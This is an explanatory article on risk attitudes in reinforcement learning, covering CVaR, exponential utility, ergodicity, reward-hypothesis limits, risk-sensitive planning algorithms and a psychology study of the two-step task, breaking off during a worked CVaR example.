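# Risk-neutral, risk-averse and risk-seeking agents in reinforcement learning

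## Expected return as the default, and three attitudes to risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action, and most methods train it to maximize its average total reward. An agent trained this way is risk-neutral, so it has no preference between a guaranteed reward of 6 and a coin toss for 12 or nothing, which also averages 6. A risk-averse agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes and takes the guaranteed reward, while a risk-seeking agent gives extra weight to good outcomes and takes the toss.

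Average return is an inadequate objective for some uses. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) gives the examples of stormwater systems, road traffic and cancer treatment, where a good average can still allow an occasional flood, collision or harmful dose. Engineers have traditionally handled such cases by planning for the worst possible disturbance, which works well when they know how bad a disturbance can get and can accept a cautious controller. Many other objectives fall between the average and the worst case. Prashanth and Fu's survey of reinforcement learning with risk objectives lists several, including exponential utility, variance, quantiles, conditional value-at-risk and prospect theory.

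### States, rewards and policies

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the position of a robot, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, often with some randomness, and the agent receives its reward. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, and not on the path that led there. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, given what it observes. The return is the total reward that the agent collects from a given point on:

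G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, γ can equal 1, and the return is then the sum of the rewards. The return is random because the same policy can lead to different rewards on different runs. The return distribution gives each possible return and its probability.

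The value function V(s) of a policy is its expected return from state s. To find it, one does not have to follow every possible future to its end. The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state s′ to which that step leads:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation. An algorithm can compute the value of every state by working backwards from the last step. If it also picks the action that maximizes the right-hand side in each state, the resulting policy has the highest possible expected return.

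Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy, which is typically a neural network that assigns a probability to each action. After the agent has acted for a while, the algorithm changes the network's parameters to make the actions taken more probable, in proportion to the return that followed them. Averaged over many episodes, the return multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions equals the gradient of the expected return, so training tends to raise the mean return. A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. The reward is a score that a person, a checking program or another model gives to the finished text.

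### One choice under three attitudes

Suppose an agent must choose once between three options. Option A gives a return of 5 for certain. Option B gives 12 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0, and option C gives 20 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0. The expected returns are 5, 6 and 5, so a risk-neutral agent chooses B. It is indifferent between A and C, although C gives 0 with probability 0.75.

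A designer expresses another attitude by replacing the mean with a different risk measure, a rule that turns a return distribution into one number by which the agent ranks its options. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of returns. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and smaller values are more risk-averse. At α = 0.5, option A scores 5 while B and C score 0, since the worst half of their outcomes are all zeros. At α = 0.9, the worst nine-tenths of B's outcomes include some wins, so B scores 5.33 and beats A again. The switch occurs at α = 6/7. CVaR can express risk-neutral and risk-averse attitudes, but not risk-seeking ones.

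The entropic value covers all three attitudes with one parameter:

(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)]

The exponential gives more weight to high returns when β is above 0, which makes the agent risk-seeking, and to low returns when β is below 0, which makes it risk-averse. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β converts the result back to the units of the reward, so a certain return of 5 is worth 5 at every β.

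| Option | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.5 | Entropic value, β = −0.2 | Entropic value, β = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5 for sure | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B: 12 with probability 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 3.03 | 8.97 |
| C: 20 with probability 0.25 | 5 | 0 | 1.41 | 13.34 |

The agent takes A at β = −0.2 and C at β = +0.2. Option B ranks first only when β is between about −0.057 and +0.041. For β near zero, the entropic value is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, an expansion that *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) uses to explain what the parameter does. The variances of A, B and C are 0, 36 and 75, so C gains most when β rises. The approximation fails further from zero. At β = −0.2, it would give C a value of −2.5, which is below C's lowest possible reward. The size of β also depends on the units of the reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by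 ten, they must divide β by ten to keep the same ranking.

A more general way to write risk measures uses quantiles. The quantile function F⁻¹(τ) gives the return below which a fraction τ of the outcomes falls. For B it is 0 up to τ = 0.5 and 12 beyond that. The mean is the plain average of the quantile function over all τ from 0 to 1, and a distortion function h turns it into a weighted average:

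∫₀¹ h′(τ) F⁻¹(τ) dτ

The function h rises from 0 to 1, and its slope h′(τ) is the weight on quantile τ. If h(τ) = τ, the weights are equal and the result is the mean. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) gives CVaR as the case h(τ) = min(τ/α, 1), which puts weight 1/α on the worst fraction α of outcomes and none on the rest. Putting more weight on the upper end makes the agent risk-seeking. If only the best quarter of outcomes counts, the options score 5, 12 and 20, so the agent chooses C.

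### Expectations add up

Expected return is the default partly because it is easier to compute. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and the Bellman equation depends on this property, which CVaR lacks. For example, two independent plays of B pay 0, 12 or 24 in total, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of the total is 6, although the CVaR of each play is 0. An algorithm that added up the CVaRs of individual steps would therefore get the wrong answer.

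Marthe and his co-authors studied which risk measures let a backward recursion find the best policy in every task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Among measures that change continuously with the return distribution, only the mean, the entropic value, and measures that always rank options the same way as one of those two qualify. The proof relies on two conditions. First, if one option ranks above another, adding the same amount to both must not reverse the order, because the recursion ignores reward that the agent has already collected. Second, the order must stay the same when the agent faces each option only with some probability and the same third option otherwise, because the best action in one state cannot depend on what would have happened in another. CVaR fails the second condition. The result holds even if the recursion stores the entire return distribution in each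 state, so missing information does not fully explain the difficulty.

A fair objection is that ease of computation doesn't make an objective desirable to, say, a hospital choosing a dosing policy. The theorem also weakens the argument a little, because exponential utility has a recursion too and so allows risk-averse and risk-seeking behaviour with little extra computation. The argument still applies to other attitudes to risk, for which an algorithm must either approximate or carry extra information, such as the running total of reward, that makes the problem larger.

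### Many episodes, or one long one

The case for maximizing the mean is stronger when an agent plays the same kind of episode many times and only the total matters. Over 100 independent plays, option A gives 500. Option B averages 600 and falls short of 500 only if the agent wins 41 times or fewer, which happens about 4% of the time. A risk-averse agent that chose A every time would very likely end up with less than if it had chosen B.

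This holds if the episodes are separate. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 1 for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, and on average one crossing in every hundred ends with the robot's destruction. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

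The problem in this example lies more in the choice of episode than in the use of the mean. If the return covers the robot's working life instead of a single trip, destroying the robot also means losing all later deliveries. Without discounting, the expected total is then higher for the safe route when the robot has 23 or more trips to make. A designer who worries about ruin can therefore address much of the problem by including these later losses in the return.

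Compounding is a harder problem to fix. The standard example comes from *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014). A player repeatedly stakes all his wealth on a fair coin. Heads multiplies it by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. Over a long game, however, heads and tails come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the starting sum. Their mean is 1.10, but three of the four are losses. As the game goes on, the mean depends on a shrinking share of increasingly rich players. A longer horizon does not help, because staking everything maximises expected wealth after any number of rounds.

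This problem is called a failure of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average along one very long run equals the average across many runs at a single moment. In the coin game, these averages differ. Baumann et al. point out that average-reward reinforcement learning, which divides the return by the number of steps and lets that number grow, does not solve the problem. It still takes an expectation first, so betting the full stake still maximizes its objective.

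In an earlier paper, *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, largely the same group (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent to choose what fraction of its wealth to stake. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, then ran the trained policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds, from a starting wealth of 100. The median final wealth was 0.00025. When they rewarded the agent for the change in the logarithm of its wealth instead, the median rose to 5,645. The best fixed stake under the logarithm, known to gamblers as the Kelly criterion, is 25% of wealth and yields growth of about 0.6% a round.

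Researchers disagree about what the logarithm's success shows. Peters and Gell-Mann argue for averaging growth over time, which they say requires no utility function once the dynamics are known. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, replies that the idea is older, going back to Kelly in 1956 and Latané in 1959, and has produced few testable predictions. He shows that in a problem with one risky and one safe asset, maximising growth gives the same portfolio as maximising expected logarithmic utility. An investor with twice that degree of risk aversion would put half as much into the risky asset, which expected utility theory allows. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) makes the opposite criticism, that an agent maximising expected utility is certain to lose utility over time unless its utility function makes growth ergodic. This claim is too strong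 in general. In the coin game, a player who stakes 12.5% bets less than the amount that maximises expected logarithmic utility, but his wealth still grows in the long run, only more slowly.

For someone who builds agents, the two camps differ less than their language suggests. Both would reject staking everything when a single player faces one long run of bets, and both would have the algorithm maximize the expectation of something other than wealth. Maximizing expected wealth still makes sense when an owner pools the winnings of many copies of the agent, but the number of copies needed to make this safe grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

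### Building the attitude into the reward

A designer doesn't have to use money or points as the reward. If the reward already measures how good an outcome is, the expected return is an expected utility, and the reward values already reflect the attitude to risk. This works perfectly for a single decision. If the agent receives the square root of each payment, the three options are worth 2.24, 1.73 and 1.12 on average, and an ordinary risk-neutral algorithm picks A.

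A broad version of this defence is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes come down to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what it requires. An agent's preferences over histories must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms of expected utility. The agent must be able to compare any two options, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. Mixing two options with the same third one must not change their order. Any option ranked between two others must be exactly as good as some mixture of those two. The paper adds a fifth axiom about time. Putting the same step before two possible futures may shrink the difference between them, but only by a discount factor that depends solely on that step.

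Some authors doubt that the axioms can account for goals in general. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a reward signal leaves no room for goals that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. For attitudes to risk, the fifth axiom is the problem. Bowling and his co-authors give an example in which the agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to add 0 or 1. If its objective penalises variance heavily enough, the best plan is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A policy that sees only the current state cannot do this, and no reward on single steps makes this plan the only best one for a risk-neutral agent.

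Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a more general limit. If two step-wise reward functions rank all possible courses of events in the same order by return, with a discount factor of 0.5 or more, then one return is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Such a change does not affect the attitude to risk, so no step-wise reward can reproduce the exponential, logarithmic or quadratic utility of an original return, or a power of it. For example, two wins at option B give a total of 24, whose square root is 4.90, but a reward of √12 at each step adds up to 6.93.

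The result is less restrictive than it sounds, for two reasons. First, Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones that training produces. If only one particular policy has to come out best, a designer can reward that policy's actions, provided that it is deterministic and depends only on the state. But the designer must then already know the policy, which defeats the purpose of learning it. Second, the theorem covers every conceivable course of events. In a tree-shaped environment, each state has only one history, so the state determines what the agent has earned so far, and any transformation of the return becomes possible. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight because the designer would have to know the environment in detail and start again for each new one.

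More memory achieves the same thing. Bowling and his co-authors note that if the reward may depend on the whole history, it can be set at each step to the increase in the agent's utility so far. The logarithmic reward did this in the coin game, where current wealth contains all the history that matters. So the claim that reward can express an agent's attitude to risk is correct for single decisions and for agents that keep track of their total, but mostly wrong when the reward depends only on the latest step.

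### How much data a tail needs

A practical reason to use the mean is that every episode helps to estimate it, whereas estimates of a measure of bad outcomes rely mainly on the few worst episodes. With 1,000 episodes and α = 0.05, only the worst 50 enter the estimate of CVaR directly.

In the delivery robot example, an agent that has watched 100 trips through the crowd has a 37% chance of having seen no accident. It would then estimate the mean at 90 points, close to the true 89.1, but it would also estimate the CVaR at α = 0.01 at 90 points, when the true value is 0. This second error is the largest that a bound from Marthe et al. allows. The bound limits the error in CVaR to the average distance between the quantiles of the estimated and true return distributions, divided by α, which here is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90.

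The mean can also be hard to estimate. In the PPO experiment on the coin game, the policy trained on plain wealth had a mean result of 115 over 100 runs. When Baumann and his co-authors ran the same policy a million times, the mean was about 48,010. A few enormous wins made up most of that average, and 100 runs were very unlikely to include one. The argument from data is sound when returns have modest upper and lower limits and no rare event dominates. When the concern is a rare disaster, a shortage of data on disasters is a poor reason to stop measuring them, though it does make a reassuring estimate less trustworthy.

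### Chance in the world and ignorance of it

The word "risk" also covers two kinds of uncertainty that call for different treatment. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the world, which remains however much the agent learns. Epistemic uncertainty is the agent's ignorance of how the world works, which shrinks with experience. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis argue that epistemic uncertainty deserves more attention in applications such as driving, where the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information.

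They represent ignorance by a belief ξ, which gives a probability to each possible model μ of the world. With a utility function U, an agent can then maximise either of two quantities:

∫ E_μ[U(return)] dξ(μ)  or  ∫ U(E_μ[return]) dξ(μ)

The first applies U to the return itself. The second applies U to the expected return under each model, so randomness within a model averages out and only differences between the models' expected returns count as risk.

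Option B could come in two versions. In one, a fair coin decides each payment. In the other, a machine pays either 12 every time or nothing every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. For a single play the return distributions are identical, so the first formula, an entropic value on the return, gives 3.03 for each when β = −0.2. It therefore responds to ignorance as well as to chance in the world, although Eriksson and Dimitrakakis present it as sensitive only to chance. The second formula separates the two versions, valuing the coin at 6, as a risk-neutral agent would, and the machine at 3.03.

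The versions differ once the agent plays repeatedly. One try shows what the machine pays. An agent with 100 plays can therefore try it once, stay if it pays, and otherwise return to option A, for a total of either 1,200 or 495. The mean is 847.5, well above the certain 500 from A, so a risk-neutral agent tries the machine. An agent that applies β = −0.2 to the total values this plan at only about 498.5, so it stays with A. It gives up an even chance of 1,200 to avoid the risk of getting 495 instead of 500.

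Aversion to ignorance can thus keep an agent from learning what it needs to know. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's small experiments only partly support this. In a grid world, averaged over about 100 runs, risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, while risk-seeking agents explored too much and lost reward as a result. In an option-pricing task, the agent with β = −0.001 was overly cautious, but agents with β = −0.01 and −0.1, which should have been even more cautious, behaved much like a risk-neutral agent.

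## Exponential utility in sequential decisions

In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Howard and Matheson (1972) extended the entropic value to problems with many steps. Their agent maximizes its certain equivalent, which is the guaranteed amount it values as much as its uncertain return. For example, at β = −0.2, the certain equivalent of one play of option B is 3.03. They also assume constant risk sensitivity, so adding 10 to every possible return raises the certain equivalent by 10.

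### Deriving the recursion

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r, moves to state s′ and from there collects a further return G′. Its total is r + G′, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp(β(r + G′)) = exp(βr) × exp(βG′)

Let V(s′) be the entropic value of the best way to continue from s′. By the definition of the entropic value, the average of exp(βG′) from s′ onwards is exp(βV(s′)). One number can therefore stand in for everything that happens after s′, which leaves only an average over the next reward and the next state. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives the recursion:

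V(s) = max over a of (1/β) log E[exp(β(r + V(s′)))]

An algorithm sets V to 0 after the last step and works backwards, as it would with the Bellman equation. It can choose the best action in each state separately, because a higher V(s′) always raises V(s). This is true even for negative β. The exponential then falls as V(s′) rises, but dividing by β reverses the direction.

The formula leaves out past reward because it does not affect the agent's choice. If the agent has earned c so far, the average exponential of every option is multiplied by exp(βc), so the ranking stays the same. Other nonlinear utility functions lack this property. An agent that maximizes the expected square root of its total prefers option A to option B when it starts with nothing. Once it has earned 100, it prefers B, whose expected square root is 10.29, compared with 10.25 for A. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision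 Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2014) shows that an ordinary Markov decision process can handle such utilities if its state includes extra information, such as the running total. The exponential agent does not need this information, but it is equally cautious whether it has large reserves or is close to ruin, which is not always what a designer wants.

Under exponential utility, the certain equivalents of independent gambles add. At β = −0.2, the average exponential for the total of two plays of option B is 0.2974, so the entropic value is log(0.2974) / (−0.2) = 6.06, twice the 3.03 for one play. The recursion treats uncertainty about the next state the same way as uncertainty about the reward. If a step gives a certain reward of 5 and then leads with equal probability to a state worth 12 or a state worth 0, its value is 5 + 3.03 = 8.03 at β = −0.2, and 11 to a risk-neutral agent.

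In a process that never ends, the total can grow without limit, so Howard and Matheson look for the stationary policy (one that follows the same rule at every step) with the highest certain equivalent gain per step. They find it by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. For a fixed policy, each step multiplies the list of values exp(βV(s)) by a matrix whose entries are transition probabilities times exp(βr). If every state can be reached from every other, the largest eigenvalue λ of this matrix determines the long-run growth, and the gain is (1/β) log λ. An agent that plays option B forever has only one state, so the matrix is the single number 0.545 and the gain is again 3.03 per play.

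The earlier approximation by mean and variance comes from expanding the exponential. For small β, exp(βG) is approximately 1 + βG + β²G²/2. Averaging this and using log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2 gives:

log E[exp(βG)] ≈ β E[G] + (β²/2)(E[G²] − E[G]²)

The last bracket is the variance, so dividing by β gives the mean plus β/2 times the variance. For option B at β = −0.02, this is 6 − 0.01 × 36 = 5.64, which matches the exact value to two decimals. The formula is exact for every β if the return is normally distributed.

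### Discounting makes the policy depend on the step

With a discount factor γ, the total is r + γG′ and the second factor in the product becomes exp(βγG′). The agent must therefore value the rest of the task with the parameter βγ instead of β:

V(s, β) = max over a of (1/β) log E[exp(β(r + γV(s′, βγ)))]

After t steps the effective parameter is βγᵗ, which shrinks towards zero. Suppose an agent with β = −0.2 and γ = 0.9 chooses among options A, B and C at every step. It takes A for the first twelve steps. At the thirteenth, its effective parameter is −0.2 × 0.9¹² = −0.0565, just past the point where the agent starts to prefer B to A, so it takes B from then on. Discounted to the start, a prize of 12 at that step is worth only about 3.4, and the agent is nearly risk-neutral about small stakes.

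The best policy is thus generally not stationary, even in a task that never ends, as Jaquette (1976) noted in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*. The agent has to count the steps. If it restarted the count at the thirteenth step, it would go back to A.

The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* refer to a discussion by Peter Whittle in which the solution depends on how one interprets discounting. For instance, one can interpret γ as the probability that the task continues after each step. Rewards are then not scaled down, β stays constant and the agent can use the same rule at every step, but it also treats an early end as a risk. Keeping β fixed in the discounted recursion also gives a stationary policy, but this policy maximizes a nested risk measure, which applies the entropic value at every step, rather than the entropic value of the discounted return.

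### Why only the exponential works

The 2023 theorem of Marthe and colleagues left only the mean and the entropic value for an exact backward recursion without discounting. Its two conditions, on mixing options and on adding a constant, show where the exponential comes from. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the mixing condition means that the objective ranks options by an expected utility E[f(G)] for some function f. Two utility functions rank all gambles alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The second condition therefore requires that for every added amount c there are numbers p and q, with p above 0, such that:

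f(x + c) = p f(x) + q

The only increasing, continuous functions that satisfy this are straight lines, which give the mean, and exponentials.

The theorem does not cover quantiles, such as the median return, because they can jump when the distribution changes slightly. The recursion still cannot maximize them, because they fail the mixing condition.

The limit is stricter for choosing a policy than for evaluating one. For a fixed policy, a backward recursion can compute the variance and all higher moments of the return if it also tracks the lower moments. But it cannot in general find the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance. With discounting, the preference order must also stay the same when all returns are multiplied by γ, and exponential utility does not meet this condition. The shrinking parameter avoids the problem by using a different objective at each step.

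### Finding the best policies for all values of β

The recursion solves the problem for one β at a time, but a designer often does not know which β to use. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) compute the best policies for a whole range of β, usually from some negative value up to 0. They call the result the optimality front, a finite list of policies, each with the values of β for which it is best. For options A, B and C, the complete list has three entries, with breakpoints at about −0.057 and +0.041.

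The list is finite because the average exponential of each policy's return is a finite sum of terms such as 0.5 exp(12β). Two different sums of this kind can be equal at only finitely many values of β, and a single policy stays best for sufficiently negative β. When a task's rewards and probabilities are drawn at random, adjacent policies on the list almost surely differ in only one action, in one state at one step.

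To find the breakpoints, the algorithm starts at β = 0 and skips values at which the best action cannot change. Option B's outcomes span a range of 12, so by Hoeffding's lemma its entropic value is at most |β| × 12²/8 = 18|β| below its mean of 6. That value therefore stays above 5 until β reaches −1/18, or about −0.0556. If A and B are the only options, the algorithm can jump straight to that point.

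From then on, the algorithm uses the rule that if the best action leads by an amount D and the returns span a range R, that action stays best until β has changed by a fraction D/R. At −0.0556, B leads by only 0.018, so this rule allows almost no movement and the algorithm switches to a minimum step, say 0.001. B still leads at −0.0566, but A leads at −0.0576, so the breakpoint lies between these two values. The search took four evaluations, while a grid with the same spacing would have needed 58. In an example from Marthe et al. with one breakpoint near 3.9, their method used 22 evaluations and the grid used 800.

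For a task with several steps, the algorithm first finds the breakpoints in every state at the last step. It then moves back one step and searches each interval of β for further values where the best action in some state changes. Breakpoints from later steps remain, so the intervals only become finer. The algorithm also stores the return distribution for each state and interval, so it can compute the entropic value at a new β without solving the task again.

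The number of breakpoints could in theory grow exponentially with the number of states and steps. It stayed small in Marthe and colleagues' experiments on random one-step problems, rising on average from 1.25 to 2.36 as the number of actions rose from 5 to 50. Because the method uses a minimum step, it can skip a policy that is best only on a very narrow interval. It also requires the transition probabilities and rewards in advance, so it is a planning method and does not yet learn from experience.

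### From β to CVaR and threshold probabilities

The front is useful even to someone who does not care about the entropic value. Suppose a designer wants to minimize the probability that the return is T or less. For negative β, the quantity exp(β(G − T)) is at least 1 whenever G ≤ T and is positive otherwise. Its average is therefore at least as large as the probability:

P(G ≤ T) ≤ exp(−βT) E[exp(βG)]

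This is Chernoff's bound. For a given β, the policy with the highest entropic value minimizes the right-hand side. One can then choose the β that gives the lowest bound.

The same inequality leads to a substitute for CVaR. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for T gives the entropic value minus (1/β) log α. The highest value of this expression over all negative β is the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced as a bound on CVaR. EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same level α, so it is more cautious.

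The error can be large enough to change the decision. At α = 0.9, option B has a CVaR of 5.33 but an EVaR of 3.30. Option A scores 5 on both, so an agent that maximizes EVaR picks A, although B has the higher CVaR. Marthe and her co-authors propose computing CVaR itself for every policy in the front and taking the best. This correctly selects B here, since B is in the front.

The test problem for both approaches was a shop that can hold ten items and decides how many to order at each of ten steps, under random demand. The front contained 20 policies. The table gives the probability of a poor total, relative to the highest achievable mean, and the CVaR.

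| Policy | At most 25% of best mean, per million runs | At most 50% of best mean, per million runs | CVaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 111 | 5,730 | 31.45 | 34.68 |
| Best according to the bound | 23.3 | 3,280 | 32.28 | 35.46 |
| Best in the front | 12.6 | 3,260 | 32.54 | 35.56 |
| Best with memory of past reward | 0.63 | 785 | not reported | not reported |

The best policy in the front reduces the risk of a very poor total to about a ninth of the risk-neutral figure, but this is still 20 times the risk under the best policy that takes past reward into account. The shop earns something at every step, so its distance from the threshold varies from run to run, and a policy based only on the stock and the time cannot adjust for this. The gain in CVaR is about 3%, but it is hard to judge how much more is possible without a figure for the best possible CVaR.

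The method did better in a grid world where the agent walks to a goal along the edge of a cliff. The agent receives reward only when it reaches the goal or falls, so remembering past reward does not help. The front contained a policy with the lowest possible probability of falling, 3.7% compared with 4.5% for the risk-neutral policy. But at β = −10, the agent stayed away from the cliff and did not try to reach the goal.

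### What a value of β means

The entropic value is often criticised because β is hard to choose. A hospital manager can understand "the average of the worst 5% of outcomes", but β = −0.2 means little to her, and its effect depends on the units of the reward. EVaR partly solves this problem by letting her choose α, from which the calculation finds β. Marthe and colleagues report that Hau and co-authors proved the resulting policy is also optimal for the entropic value at some β, so it needs no memory of past reward. But α is harder to interpret in EVaR than in the average of the worst outcomes, because EVaR is only a bound on that average.

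The front is more practical because the manager can compare the return distributions of a few policies without having to think about β. It also gives the agent a set of stored policies.

Game theory gives another way to understand β, and *Risk Sensitive MDPs* shows how for the long-run average version of the problem. For negative β, the entropic value is the lowest total that an imaginary opponent can achieve by changing the probabilities, where the total is the agent's mean result plus a penalty for the change. The penalty is 1/|β| times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities are from the true ones. For option B at β = −0.2, the opponent cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 8.3%. This lowers the mean to 1.00 and adds a penalty of 2.03, which gives the same 3.03 as before. A more negative β protects against larger errors in the model, which is useful to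 a designer who worries that her model is wrong, though she still has to decide how large an error to expect.

### Estimating an exponential from data

The other main objection is that the average of an exponential is hard to estimate. At β = −0.2, a return 50 points lower than another counts exp(10), or about 22,000, times as much in the average, so one very bad episode can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

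Learning algorithms show this clearly. Q-learning is a standard method that stores an estimate Q of the value of each action in each state and moves it a little towards each new result. Marthe and colleagues describe a version for the entropic value, due to Vivek Borkar:

Q ← (1/β) log[(1 − η) exp(βQ) + η exp(β(r + V′))]

Here η is the learning rate and V′ is the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose Q is 50, η is 0.1 and the next result is 0. A risk-neutral algorithm lowers its estimate to 45, while the entropic version with β = −0.2 lowers it to 11.5. If the result after that is 50, the entropic estimate rises only to 12.0, and it takes more than 70 results of 50 in a row to get back near 50. A smaller η makes the drop smaller but also slows learning.

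Liang and Luo (2024), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, measure the difficulty by regret, the total amount by which an agent falls short of the best policy while it learns. They study algorithms that estimate whole return distributions and shift some probability from the worst outcomes to the best, which encourages the agent to try actions it knows little about. For tasks of n steps with rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on regret contains the factor:

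(exp(|β|n) − 1) / |β|

Near β = 0, this is approximately n. With 100 steps and |β| = 0.1, it is about 220,000, or 2,200 times the risk-neutral value of 100. Because the bound on regret per episode is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, reaching the same guarantee would take nearly five million times as many episodes.

Distributional methods do not remove this problem. Liang and Luo's regret bound matches the best earlier one, which Fei and co-authors obtained in 2021 without tracking distributions. One of Liang and Luo's two main algorithms is also equivalent to a method that stores only single values. They prove that for positive β, the risk-seeking case that matters in language-model training, every algorithm has regret that grows exponentially with βn on some tasks, although with a smaller exponent than in their upper bound.

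They advise keeping |β| at around 1/n, where the exponential factor disappears and the bound is close to the risk-neutral one. This limits how cautious the agent can be. By Hoeffding's lemma, an agent with β = −1/n never values a policy more than n/8 below its mean return, an eighth of the largest possible return.

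## Avoiding the worst outcomes over several steps

CVaR is easier to explain than the entropic value but harder to use over several steps. An agent with exponential utility can ignore the reward it has already collected, but an agent that guards against the worst outcomes of a whole plan often needs to take that reward into account. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) used CVaR to model how people make decisions in stages and compared three ways of applying it over time.

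### Risk aversion in the two-step task

The two-step task is a standard experiment in psychology. On each of 200 trials, a participant chooses between two pictures. Each picture leads to its usual second-stage state 70% of the time and to the other state 30%. Each state offers two coloured squares, and the participant chooses one and either wins or gets nothing. The chances of winning differ among the four squares and drift from trial to trial, so participants have to keep learning.

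Gagne and Dayan reanalysed data that Claire Gillan and co-authors had collected from more than 2,000 people, and kept the 792 participants who had responded on every trial. Their model assumes that a participant estimates each square's chance of winning, with a variance that measures how uncertain the estimate is. The variance is larger for squares that the participant has not tried recently. The model uses the estimate and its variance to calculate a CVaR for each square, and squares with a higher CVaR are more likely to be chosen. For the first choice, it combines a value learned directly from past wins with one calculated from the 70/30 probabilities.

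They compared the CVaR model with a risk-neutral version, in which α is always 1 and only the estimates matter. They used the Bayesian information criterion, which measures misfit and includes a penalty for extra parameters. It averaged 368.8 for the CVaR model and 371.5 for the risk-neutral one. The difference is small, and the CVaR model was better for only 40.2% of participants. For many of these people, however, the improvement was substantial, and many had a fitted α below 0.2. A risk-seeking version of the model fitted the data less well.

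A participant with α = 0.2 judges a square by the lowest fifth of the plausible values for its chance of winning. This differs from judging it by the worst fifth of its payments, which would all be 0 for any square that wins less than 80% of the time. The fitted α therefore mainly describes aversion to what Eriksson and Dimitrakakis call epistemic uncertainty, which here is ignorance of the chance of winning. Gagne and Dayan acknowledge that their measure includes this uncertainty, and they call both it and the randomness of the payments "risk" to match the terminology of finance and machine learning.

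The reanalysis raised the fitted learning rate of risk-averse participants and lowered their fitted tendency to repeat the previous choice. A simulation shows why. The model had to choose option A for six trials and could then switch to option B. A stopped giving rewards after trial 7. With α = 1, the model switched on trial 10, and with α = 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it switched on trials 11, 12 and 13. The more cautious versions stayed with A longer because they had less information about B than about A. A model that uses only averages can explain this delay only as slow learning or habit. When Gagne and Dayan fitted such a model to simulated choices from a risk-averse agent with no habits, it estimated a habit the agent didn't have and underestimated the learning rate. Risk aversion did not fully explain the real participants' choices, though, since the CVaR model fit them less well when habit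 was removed.

The individual values of α are approximate, as the rank correlation between the true and the recovered α was 0.71 in simulated data. The task is too simple to show which form of CVaR people use, because all three forms gave equivalent results for the 792 participants. The comparison therefore relies on worked examples and simulations.

### An agent that abandons its plan

The forms differ because CVaR can rank the same options differently at different times. Suppose an agent uses α = 0.75. A coin toss sends it to a bad state, where it gets 0, or a good state, where it can choose between a certain 10 and a gamble that gives 8 or 16 with equal probability.

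| Plan for the good state | Possible returns | CVaR at the start | CVaR in the good state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the certain 10 | 0 (50%), 10 (50%) | 3.33 | 10 |
| Gamble | 0 (50%), 8 (25%), 16 (25%) | 2.67 | 10.67 |

From the start, the worst three-quarters of outcomes include the whole bad state, with probability 0.5, and another 0.25 from the good state. If the agent takes the certain option, the average of these outcomes is (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 10) / 0.75 = 3.33. If it gambles, the 0.25 from the good state consists only of 8s, and the average is 2.67. The agent therefore plans to take the certain 10.

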